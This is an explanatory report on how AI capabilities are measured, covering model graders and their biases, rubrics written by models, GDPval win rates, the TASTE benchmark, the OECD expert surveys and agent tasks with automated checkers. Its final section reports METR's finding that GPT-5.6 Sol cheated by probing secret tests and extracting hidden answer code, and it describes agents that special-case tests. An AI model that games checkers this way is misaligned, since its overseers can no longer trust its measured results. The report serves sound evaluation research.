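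The sample included only plans that the grader had passed, so the 70% figure isn't its error rate across all plans. The sample could reveal undeserved passes but no undeserved failures, so even a grader that made random errors in both directions would look lenient, although the common fault in these plans points to real leniency. A downgraded plan can also still be feasible, for instance if it drops from 8 to 6. Pencharz and colleagues say the remedy depends on whether naming the vector matters for success. The experts can remove the requirement if it doesn't, or state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong if it does.

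*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) is much more encouraging about model graders. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in the graders' overall generosity explained 0.2%. Most of the rest came from graders disagreeing about particular answers. More reasoning effort improved Luna's own answers from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks, but it moved no grader's average grade by more than 0.6 points. More expensive models also gave nearly the same grades.

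Lin also removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Agreement, measured as the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the graders, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, without the detailed criteria and levels. When Lin removed the official answer as well, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. Graders could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but they did much worse where they needed the official answer to check against. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks that never had an official answer, so the result about official answers is based on nine questions.

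The two findings are compatible because Lin measured whether model graders agree with one another, while AISI measured whether its grader agreed with human experts. If every model grader accepted a generic vector, for example, they would all give each petunia plan the same inflated score. The scores would be wrong even though the plan explained nearly all the variance and the choice of grader almost none.

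No human graded the answers in Lin's study, but Lin included two checks on correctness. A blank answer sheet always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers averaged 99%. These checks show that the graders can recognise a missing answer and a perfect one, but they don't cover answers like the disputed petunia plans, which were detailed but fell short on a specific requirement. The tasks also differ, because most of Lin's questions had an official answer to compare against, while a petunia plan can take many valid routes.

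Model graders often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks that also had human grades. They compared three low-cost language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed answers and write no text. On all seven sets of items with graded levels, the model graders agreed with one another more than with the human grades. When the decision model Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Some of these answers may not have been wrong, because the human grades are imperfect and the human raters had somewhat different instructions from the models. Still, agreement among three model graders is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent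 experts.

Agreement between graders can even increase without the grades becoming more accurate. Han and Kim had five model graders score news summaries, found the parts of the rubric the graders disagreed about most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts. The graders' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. These edits didn't use human grades, whereas AISI's repair of the vector requirement would start with experts deciding what the rubric should require.

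Studies comparing model graders with human graders give mixed results. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people applied a rubric to answers from Brazilian university entrance exams and agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The model grader agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64, and most of its errors gave too much credit. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model was too strict. It marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution. An official answer can therefore mislead a grader when a problem has several good solutions. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that the best model graders could replace one or two human raters without lowering the group's agreement, but that most combinations of model and prompt lowered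 it.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for the specific task is the best way to bring model graders closer to human graders. This roughly fits Lin's result, because an official answer is also specific to the question. Evaluators should probably spend more effort on specifying what a good answer to each question contains than on finding the most intelligent grader. The petunia check shows why they still need some expert grades.

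### Length, order and family

When model graders compare answers or rate them without a rubric, they can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers written by themselves or related models. A rubric reduces some of these biases but doesn't reliably remove them.

Among answers to the same question in Lin's study, longer ones usually scored higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. Graders may not be rewarding length itself, because Claude Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored almost the same on average, 86.8% against 87.5%. Lin explains the correlation by saying that more complete answers tend to be both longer and better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by testing graders on replies padded with filler and on replies cut short. Three graders favoured the padded replies and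 a Claude model slightly disfavoured them, but all four usually preferred a complete reply to a shortened one. For essays, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that a model could be more or less sensitive to length than human raters, depending on the dataset.

Some evaluators adjust scores for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates how scores change with answer length, then adjusts each score relative to an answer of median length. This reduces the benefit of padding, but it could also penalise completeness if answers are longer because they cover more of the rubric. It is best to report both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, as that benchmark does.

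A grader that chooses a score from a list is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may choose some positions in the list more often than others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as graders on five-point rubrics, rotating the scores so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first position, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all positions about equally often.

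The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a grader scored several criteria at once, changing their order moved the average score on one criterion by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. When Xu and colleagues ranked answers by averaging over rotated orders instead of using only the usual order, the top answer out of four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Shuffling the order and averaging the results reduces this bias, and most of the benefit comes from the first three to five orders. Grading ten times in the same order gave only 8% of the improvement that ten different orders gave, so taking the median of repeated gradings doesn't fix the bias.

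Lin found no sign that Luna or Sonnet favoured its own family's answers, and AISI hasn't found graders favouring their own outputs either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) did find this bias when 12 models graded one another's work, including on criteria that a program could check. In one experiment, the models judged whether computer programs passed specific tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as an unrelated model's. Such errors were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right overall, but nearly all of them would be in its own favour if it graded equal numbers of failures from itself and one other model. The bias varied a lot between graders, and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear sign of it in the same experiment.

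Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The researchers measured these bonuses against the majority verdict of five models, so their size relative to doctors' judgements is uncertain. Using a panel of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias was also much weaker when models graded with a rubric than when they compared their own answer directly with another model's.

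These results don't necessarily conflict. Lin's graders usually had an official answer, and the main graders included only one model per family. AISI compared its graders with experts on its own question sets. Own-family bias seems to depend on the grader and the task. An evaluator who uses GPT-5 to rank GPT-5 against its competitors should check for this bias, or use a grader from a family that isn't in the ranking. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a statistical model that estimates such biases along with the abilities being measured.

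### Rubrics written by models

Experts take a long time to write a rubric for every task, so evaluators increasingly have language models do it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of replies. Human annotators wrote a checklist of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request, without seeing the replies. Model graders then had to pick the reply that people had preferred. They did this without a rubric, with a rubric they had written, and with the human-written checklist.

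| Model grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some graders scored below the 50% expected from random choice because Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. The absolute scores therefore don't apply to ordinary grading. But the graders and replies were the same in all three conditions, so the gain of 22 to 28 points from human rubrics is good evidence that the models' own rubrics were missing something important.

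In one example, a user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The model-written rubric was about the calculation, so the grader passed a reply that assumed 3% and failed the one that asked. The same fault would be serious in bookkeeping, where the right response to an unexplained payment is often to ask the owner. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

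Even with human rubrics, accuracy levelled off at about 85%. In one case, a grader noticed that a reply lacked a required piece of code but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. A bad rubric can also be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on another set of comparisons from 55.6% to 42.9%.

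Model-written rubrics did better in a study of medical notes. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical appointments into notes. Two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each of 823 cases, and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. A model grader used each rubric to rank ten notes per case. The study measured how similar the rankings were using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

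For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other at 0.47 to 0.57, while a clinician's rubric agreed with o3's at only 0.34 to 0.44. For the three later versions, agreement was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and o3. This change was partly due to better notes. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, which left fewer differences to rank, and the clinicians' agreement with each other fell. But this ceiling effect can't explain why agreement with o3's rubrics held steady or rose slightly. Several of the researchers work for Hyperscribe's developer, which also paid for the clinicians' work.

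Medical notes are probably easier for a model to write rubrics for than the requests in *RubricBench*, because the model had the transcript and the patient's record and could list what an accurate note should include. For the savings question, it had to infer that a good reply wouldn't contain a calculation. Expert approval of a rubric also doesn't guarantee that automated scores will match the experts' scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts rated all the model-generated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the automated scores correlated with the experts' own at only 0.54. That was close to the agreement among the human graders, so part of the problem may be that the work is hard to grade consistently.

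Cost is the main argument for using models to write rubrics. Shah and colleagues estimate that a rubric costs $29.50 when a clinician writes it and $0.02 when o3 does. They recommend using model-written rubrics for wide coverage and checking them against clinicians' rubrics.

Shah and colleagues also have a useful test for whether a rubric works. Before writing a rubric, each clinician chose the best and worst of several notes for the same case. The model grader then scored both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Only about half of the clinicians' rubrics passed, so even experts often fail to put their preferences into a form that a model can apply. Shah and colleagues didn't apply this test to o3's rubrics, but an evaluator could do so with little effort, because an expert would only have to choose the best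 and worst answers.

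## Expert ratings of AI work, and expert estimates of what AI could do

Experts can measure AI capabilities directly, by grading work that an AI has done, or indirectly, by estimating what AI could do. OpenAI's GDPval uses the first method, and a series of OECD surveys used the second, which doesn't involve running an AI. Experts disagree a lot under both methods. Graders often disagree about what counts as good work, and estimators often disagree about which AI system to imagine.

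### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set out to test AI on work that employers pay for. They took the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. From each, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, leaving out those with too little computer-based work. This gave them 44 occupations, including accountants, nurses and software developers.

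Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, which serves as the human baseline. At least three people reviewed each task. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 tasks, five per occupation, and their main results come from this set. These tasks take a professional about seven hours each on average.

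To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. That is about a year of full-time work for one person, so few evaluators could repeat it for every new model.

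### What a win rate means

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the graders prefer the AI's work. Many reports add ties to this share, which puts parity above 50%. Suppose accountants make 100 comparisons between an AI's accounts and a bookkeeper's, and the AI wins 36, ties 12 and loses 52. Its win-or-tie rate is 48%. If the two were equally good and the graders still called 12 ties, the AI would win 44 and lose 44, for a win-or-tie rate of 56%. The AI is therefore eight points short of parity, rather than the two points suggested by comparing its rate with 50%.

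Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. This put it close to their level, though the figure slightly overstates how close because it includes ties.

A win rate also treats every loss the same. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a set of GPT-5's losses to other experts and asked how bad the work was. The experts rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% or so unfit for use. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. These differences would matter to the bicycle shop's owner, who could still use slightly clumsy accounts but not ones that understate the tax bill.

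Patwardhan and colleagues also used win rates to estimate how much time a model could save. They imagined a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if the model's work isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the professional's own time and *w* the win rate, the expected time is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

The professional's time to do a task, *H*, averaged 404 minutes, and the time to review the model's output, *R*, averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using the model this way makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast, although the model itself works 90 times as fast as the professional.

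| Model | Win rate | Model's speed relative to a professional | Professional's speed-up after review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

With these times, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, would have slowed its user down. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the professional gets nothing from a losing attempt, and many of GPT-5's losses were usable. But it also ignores the damage from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes it too optimistic in that respect.

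### How often the graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the professional's. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so opposite verdicts count as 0 and a tie against a win counts as 0.5. On this measure, agreement between experts averaged 71%.

That agreement rate is lower than it sounds, because two graders who chose at random would agree 50% of the time. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons removes much of the noise in individual verdicts, but not a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for polished slides.

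OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5 points behind, but the gap is more substantial when compared with the 50% agreement expected by chance, which the experts exceeded by 21 points and the grader by 16. The grader agreed less well with the experts when it judged OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits the own-family bias that Pombal and colleagues found in GPT-5. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of them because they required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

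Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models. Experts agree more easily when one piece of work is clearly worse than when both are good. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a win rate has no fixed upper limit, because an evaluator can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's once AI overtakes it. But the comparisons will probably become noisier as both sides' work improves.

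### What blinding cannot hide

The graders didn't see who had made each piece of work, and the researchers removed model names from the files. They left the style and content alone, because changing them would have changed the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. A grader who noticed these signs could guess that an AI had done the work and rate it higher or lower as a result. An evaluator could check for this by asking graders, after each comparison, which piece they think came from an AI.

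Presentation also affects the score more directly. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, and a single win rate combines the two. Some clients want good-looking slides, so it is reasonable to count appearance, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the bicycle shop's accounts are correct should ask graders about correctness separately.

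Some of GPT-5's formatting faults were also easy to fix. The researchers told it to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. They also let it make four attempts and used a second copy of GPT-5 to pick the best. With these changes, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points, so the original score partly reflected weak elicitation.

### What GDPval leaves out

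Patwardhan and colleagues call the benchmark a limited first version. It covers only work that someone can do alone at a computer. They excluded tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. For a bookkeeper, this would leave out phoning a supplier about an odd invoice, and possibly work that requires accounting software.

GDPval prompts also contain the whole context, whereas workers often have to find out what a task is before starting it. GDPval tested how much this matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context. Win rates were also lower on longer tasks, and highest on those that take a professional less than two hours.

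A high win rate on GDPval is good evidence that a model can produce a professional-quality document from a clear brief, but weaker evidence that it can do the job, which also involves finding out what to produce.

### GDPval in 2026

The scores from the original study describe models from 2025 and earlier, and current models are much stronger. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, later scores often come from a model grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much useful work AI produces for the energy it uses, ran five models on the 220 public tasks and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to compare the results with professionals' work. In a check on one of the five models, GLM 5.2, the grader's verdicts matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). This figure isn't comparable with the 66% for OpenAI's grader, because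 Zeinali and colleagues counted a tie as a win and gave no half marks for near misses. It is also rough, since it is based on only 32 comparisons.

Zeinali and colleagues' most useful result for evaluators is that GLM 5.2 matched or beat professionals who had used AI about half as often as it did those who had worked alone. The professionals who used AI also needed about 23% less time.

"As good as a professional" means something different once professionals use AI themselves. Comparing a model's work with unassisted work shows whether the model has reached the standard that people set without AI. An owner deciding whether to replace a bookkeeper who already uses AI needs a comparison with AI-assisted work, which a model can fail even if it does well against unassisted professionals.

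### When experts' preferences are the answer key

In GDPval, the experts' verdicts are the result. Evaluators can also use such verdicts as an answer key to test an AI's own judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks from advanced AI. A model has to pick which of two research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in sets of three, with each set responding to one question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each set. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined the discussion.

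Overall agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49% afterwards. But among the judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. It was higher still when the two scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgements, made after discussion, with a gap of at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

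They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these labels. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83%.

In a simple model, such disagreement limits the score of any judge. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *q* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then score about 87%, because the label would be wrong for the other 13% of pairs. With 53% agreement, *q* is about 0.62, and a perfect judge would score about 62%.

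These figures are rough because real researchers differ in skill and share some mistakes, but they show why the filtering was necessary. They also show that a second researcher would score roughly 77% and that a better judge could score higher. After filtering, the test covers only the clearer choices, so a model that does well on it may still be poor at the closer ones that researchers disagree about.

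Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found it confusing. Clearer writing and more time could fix much of this. More careful reading wouldn't settle the cases where the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21%).

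Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general benchmarks of agent tasks.

The models had difficulty partly because they tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question behind it, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A low TASTE score can therefore reflect a poor grasp of the instructions as well as poor research judgement.

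On the LessWrong forum, a commenter objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time in *TASTE* to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 10 minutes per proposal (90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals), and the commenter noted that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable, given that GDPval's graders took over an hour for each comparison. *TASTE* is better evidence about quick first impressions of a proposal than about the judgement a researcher would reach after looking up earlier work.

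### Asking experts what AI could do

In a 2016 pilot, the OECD asked experts to estimate whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The OECD later concluded that AI already outperformed most people on basic information processing. This conclusion was based on the experts' estimates, since no AI had taken the test.

*Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes how the OECD repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy with 11 computer scientists in December 2021. The experts rated each question from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"), with 50% for "maybe". They had to assume that developers could spend up to a year and $1 million adapting existing techniques to the test. The OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as yes and ratings of 0% and 25% as no, then took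 the majority answer. Four more experts rated the numeracy questions in September 2022, so the numeracy results below combine ratings from 15 people.

| Difficulty of question | Literacy: share AI could answer | Literacy: average adult | Literacy: questions with two-thirds agreement | Numeracy: share AI could answer | Numeracy: questions with two-thirds agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 90% | 7 of 7 | 67% | 2 of 9 |
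| Level 2 | 93% | 68% | 14 of 15 | 75% | 11 of 21 |
| Level 3 | about 70% | 43% | 20 of 23 | 63% | 4 of 20 |
| Level 4 and above | about 70% | 20% | 7 of 12 | 40% | 1 of 6 |

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* estimates from these ratings that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The experts also expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

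The experts agreed fairly broadly about the literacy questions but not about the numeracy questions. On numeracy, five of the 15 experts gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%. The percentages reported for numeracy don't show this split. A figure such as 63% for Level 3 questions comes from narrow majorities in a divided group, and few experts may have thought that AI could answer about 63% of the questions.

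The numbers also depend on how the OECD counted the expert ratings. For the hardest numeracy questions, the share that AI could answer was 40% in the main analysis and 25% when less certain ratings got less weight. These shares include only the few questions on which most experts agreed, so 40% is two questions out of five and 25% is one out of four.

### One general system or several narrow ones

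The experts who disagreed about the numeracy test were mostly imagining different systems. The test included tables, maps, charts and pictures as well as text. For one question, test takers had to use a salesperson's mileage log to calculate the last trip's expenses, multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts argued that developers could train a system on many similar logs, so they rated the question as solvable. Others agreed that developers could solve this question, but gave it a low rating because they doubted that a single system could handle the whole test.

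The high and low ratings can both be right, because the experts had different kinds of AI system in mind. One optimist proposed training a separate system for each kind of question and adding a program to send each question to the right one. That might have passed the test, but the experts thought such a collection would fail if the questions changed slightly. Experts who gave low ratings tended to imagine a single system trained on text and images together, a technology still at an early stage. The OECD had told the experts to think of one system for the whole test, but some still judged each question on its own.

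The OECD then rewrote its instructions. Before they started, the experts got a description of the skills the test measures and nine sample questions. They had to describe a system that could handle every question. The OECD also replaced the $1 million budget with the budget of a major commercial AI project, because the original experts considered this more realistic.

Four specialists in mathematical reasoning tried the new version in September 2022. They found the instructions clear, and the variety of questions no longer confused them. Their ratings still ranged from very negative to mostly positive. In discussion, though, all four agreed that AI couldn't yet pass the test but probably would within a year. Three of them gave middling or high ratings because the instructions allowed a year of development. The fourth gave low ratings, based on AI as it was that day.

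The new instructions solved one problem but exposed another. The OECD concluded that it should shorten the time allowed for development so that ratings would describe current AI. Without the discussion, the four sets of numbers would have looked like a deep disagreement about what AI could do. An evaluator who asks accountants or computer scientists whether AI could close the bicycle shop's books should therefore name a system and date, and ask for reasons along with the ratings.

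### Estimates for whole work tasks

In July 2022, the OECD moved from school-like questions to tasks from occupational exams. In *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, Kalamova reports how 12 experts rated 13 tasks from six occupations on the same 0% to 100% scale. Their average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. A majority thought AI could do four of the tasks and couldn't do five others, and there was no majority on the remaining four. Individual experts' average confidence ranged from 30% to 73%. Four robotics specialists were more optimistic than the rest, although such a small group could differ by chance.

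The task descriptions may have influenced the ratings. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. In cosmetology, the experts gave 35% to a briefly described manicure and 19% to a thoroughly described chemical wave, in which the cosmetologist curls a client's hair. The manicure may be easier, since it involves less risk to the client, but a short description can also hide the difficult parts of a task. The description of another task, building a 3D computer model, didn't name the object, so the experts had to guess whether it was something like a cup or a car. The OECD could have separated the two explanations by giving some experts a short description of a task and others a long one.

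The experts liked having each task broken into steps, but a system that can do each step may still fail the whole task because errors accumulate. If an AI gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

In September 2022, the OECD tried another approach with nine of the tasks. The experts now rated underlying abilities, such as language understanding and dexterity, on three-level scales. They rated each ability twice, once for current AI and once for what the job requires of a person. The OECD hoped this would help the experts focus on technology they understood rather than on unfamiliar workplaces. The experts found the categories vague and the scales confusing. For instance, the example of basic performance on the scale for generating language was web search results, which are closer to looking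 something up than to generating language. Many experts answered "don't know" when asked about AI's ability.

Some tasks also ranked differently in the two studies. The studies were only two months apart, so the change probably came from the method more than from progress in AI. The 2022 ratings were out of date within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and the experts said in follow-up meetings that it had narrowed some of the language and reasoning gaps they had identified.

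### From estimates to capability indicators

These difficulties led the OECD to look at direct tests of AI systems. Staneva describes direct measures as more objective than expert judgement, but notes that they don't cover all the skills that matter in work and education. Hundreds of benchmarks existed, and the OECD needed a way to choose the good ones, sort them by the ability they test and combine them into a few measures that policymakers could understand. It commissioned researchers to work on each problem. One team developed criteria for describing and comparing benchmarks, and tried the criteria on 36 benchmarks.

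Experts therefore still have a large role, but their job is to decide which test results count as evidence of which ability, rather than to guess whether an imagined system could pass a test. They can still disagree, but others can check their reasoning against published results.

In June 2025, the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, developed over five years with help from more than 50 experts. The nine indicators cover language, creativity, problem solving, vision, handling objects, controlling robots, dealing with other people, learning and remembering, and thinking critically. Each has five levels, with the abilities that are hardest for AI at the top. According to the OECD, each level has a short description of what AI at that level can do accurately and consistently. This addresses one of the main complaints about the 2022 scales, which was that their levels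 had few concrete examples. The OECD later responded to a first round of peer review in a technical report, which also includes a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, that it had left out of the trial version.

Keeping the ratings current is one of the project's two priorities for 2026, according to the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*. The OECD (2026) has also used the indicators to compare AI with the requirements of different occupations. Digital Watch reports in *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* that office and administrative support jobs are the closest match. In US statistics, this group includes bookkeeping clerks. The match means that AI's rated abilities are close to those the jobs require, not that anyone has watched an AI do the jobs. The experts' point about accumulating errors still applies, so an AI could have every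 ability that a bookkeeper needs and still get the month-end close wrong.

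## Agent tasks and open-ended projects

An agent task would test the AI directly by having it do the bicycle shop's month-end close. Most agent tasks come from software engineering, though, because code is easier to check automatically than most other work.

### A software repair task

Suppose the shop's accounting software spreads a £1,000 annual insurance premium over 12 months by rounding each month's share to £83.33. The shares add up to £999.96, which is 4p less than the premium. An evaluator could turn this bug into an agent task.

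The *environment* is an isolated computer that holds the software's code and a customer's report of the missing 4p. The agent's *tools* let it read and edit files and run commands. A *scaffold*, the program that connects the model to these tools, carries out each command and sends the result back to the model, which chooses its next step. The evaluator sets a *budget*, which limits time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The *end state* is the code as it stands when the agent stops or the budget runs out.

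Another program, the *checker*, then tests the end state. One test might enter the £1,000 premium and confirm that the 12 monthly amounts add up to £1,000. Others would confirm that features which worked before the repair still work. The agent succeeds if the code passes every test. Because the checker tests only the end state, an agent that tries six bad repairs before a good one gets the same mark as one that succeeds at once.

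SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, uses real bug reports from open-source projects and checks each solution with the tests that came with the project's own fix. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scores 93.9% on it, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker can pass wrong work. If the tests try only a premium of £1,000, an agent could pass them by adding a line that handles that amount and leaving the bug in place for every other amount. Tests are also a poor measure of whether code is clear or easy to maintain, so a project's maintainers may reject code that passes them all.

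Some agents go further and exploit the test itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

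METR found that its measurement of the model depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed fairly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice for a claim about what the model reliably does, but it may understate what the model could do, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly.

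A checker can also fail correct work. In the insurance task, a sensible repair adds the spare 4p to one of the months. If the tests require it in December and the agent puts it in January, the repair fails, even though the bug report didn't specify a month. The fault is then in the task description or the test, and a better agent wouldn't necessarily do better.

The two kinds of error affect strong and weak models differently. Let *s* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *m* the share of right work that the checker fails, and *w* the share of wrong work that it passes. The measured score is:

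*s* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*) × *w*

If a checker fails 5% of right work and passes 10% of wrong work, a model that really solves 90% of the tasks scores 86.5%, and one that solves 20% scores 27%. The checker's errors shrink the gap between the two models from 70 percentage points to 59.5. In practice, the share of wrong work that passes, *w*, also varies between models, because a model that is good at finding exploits can get more wrong work past the checker.

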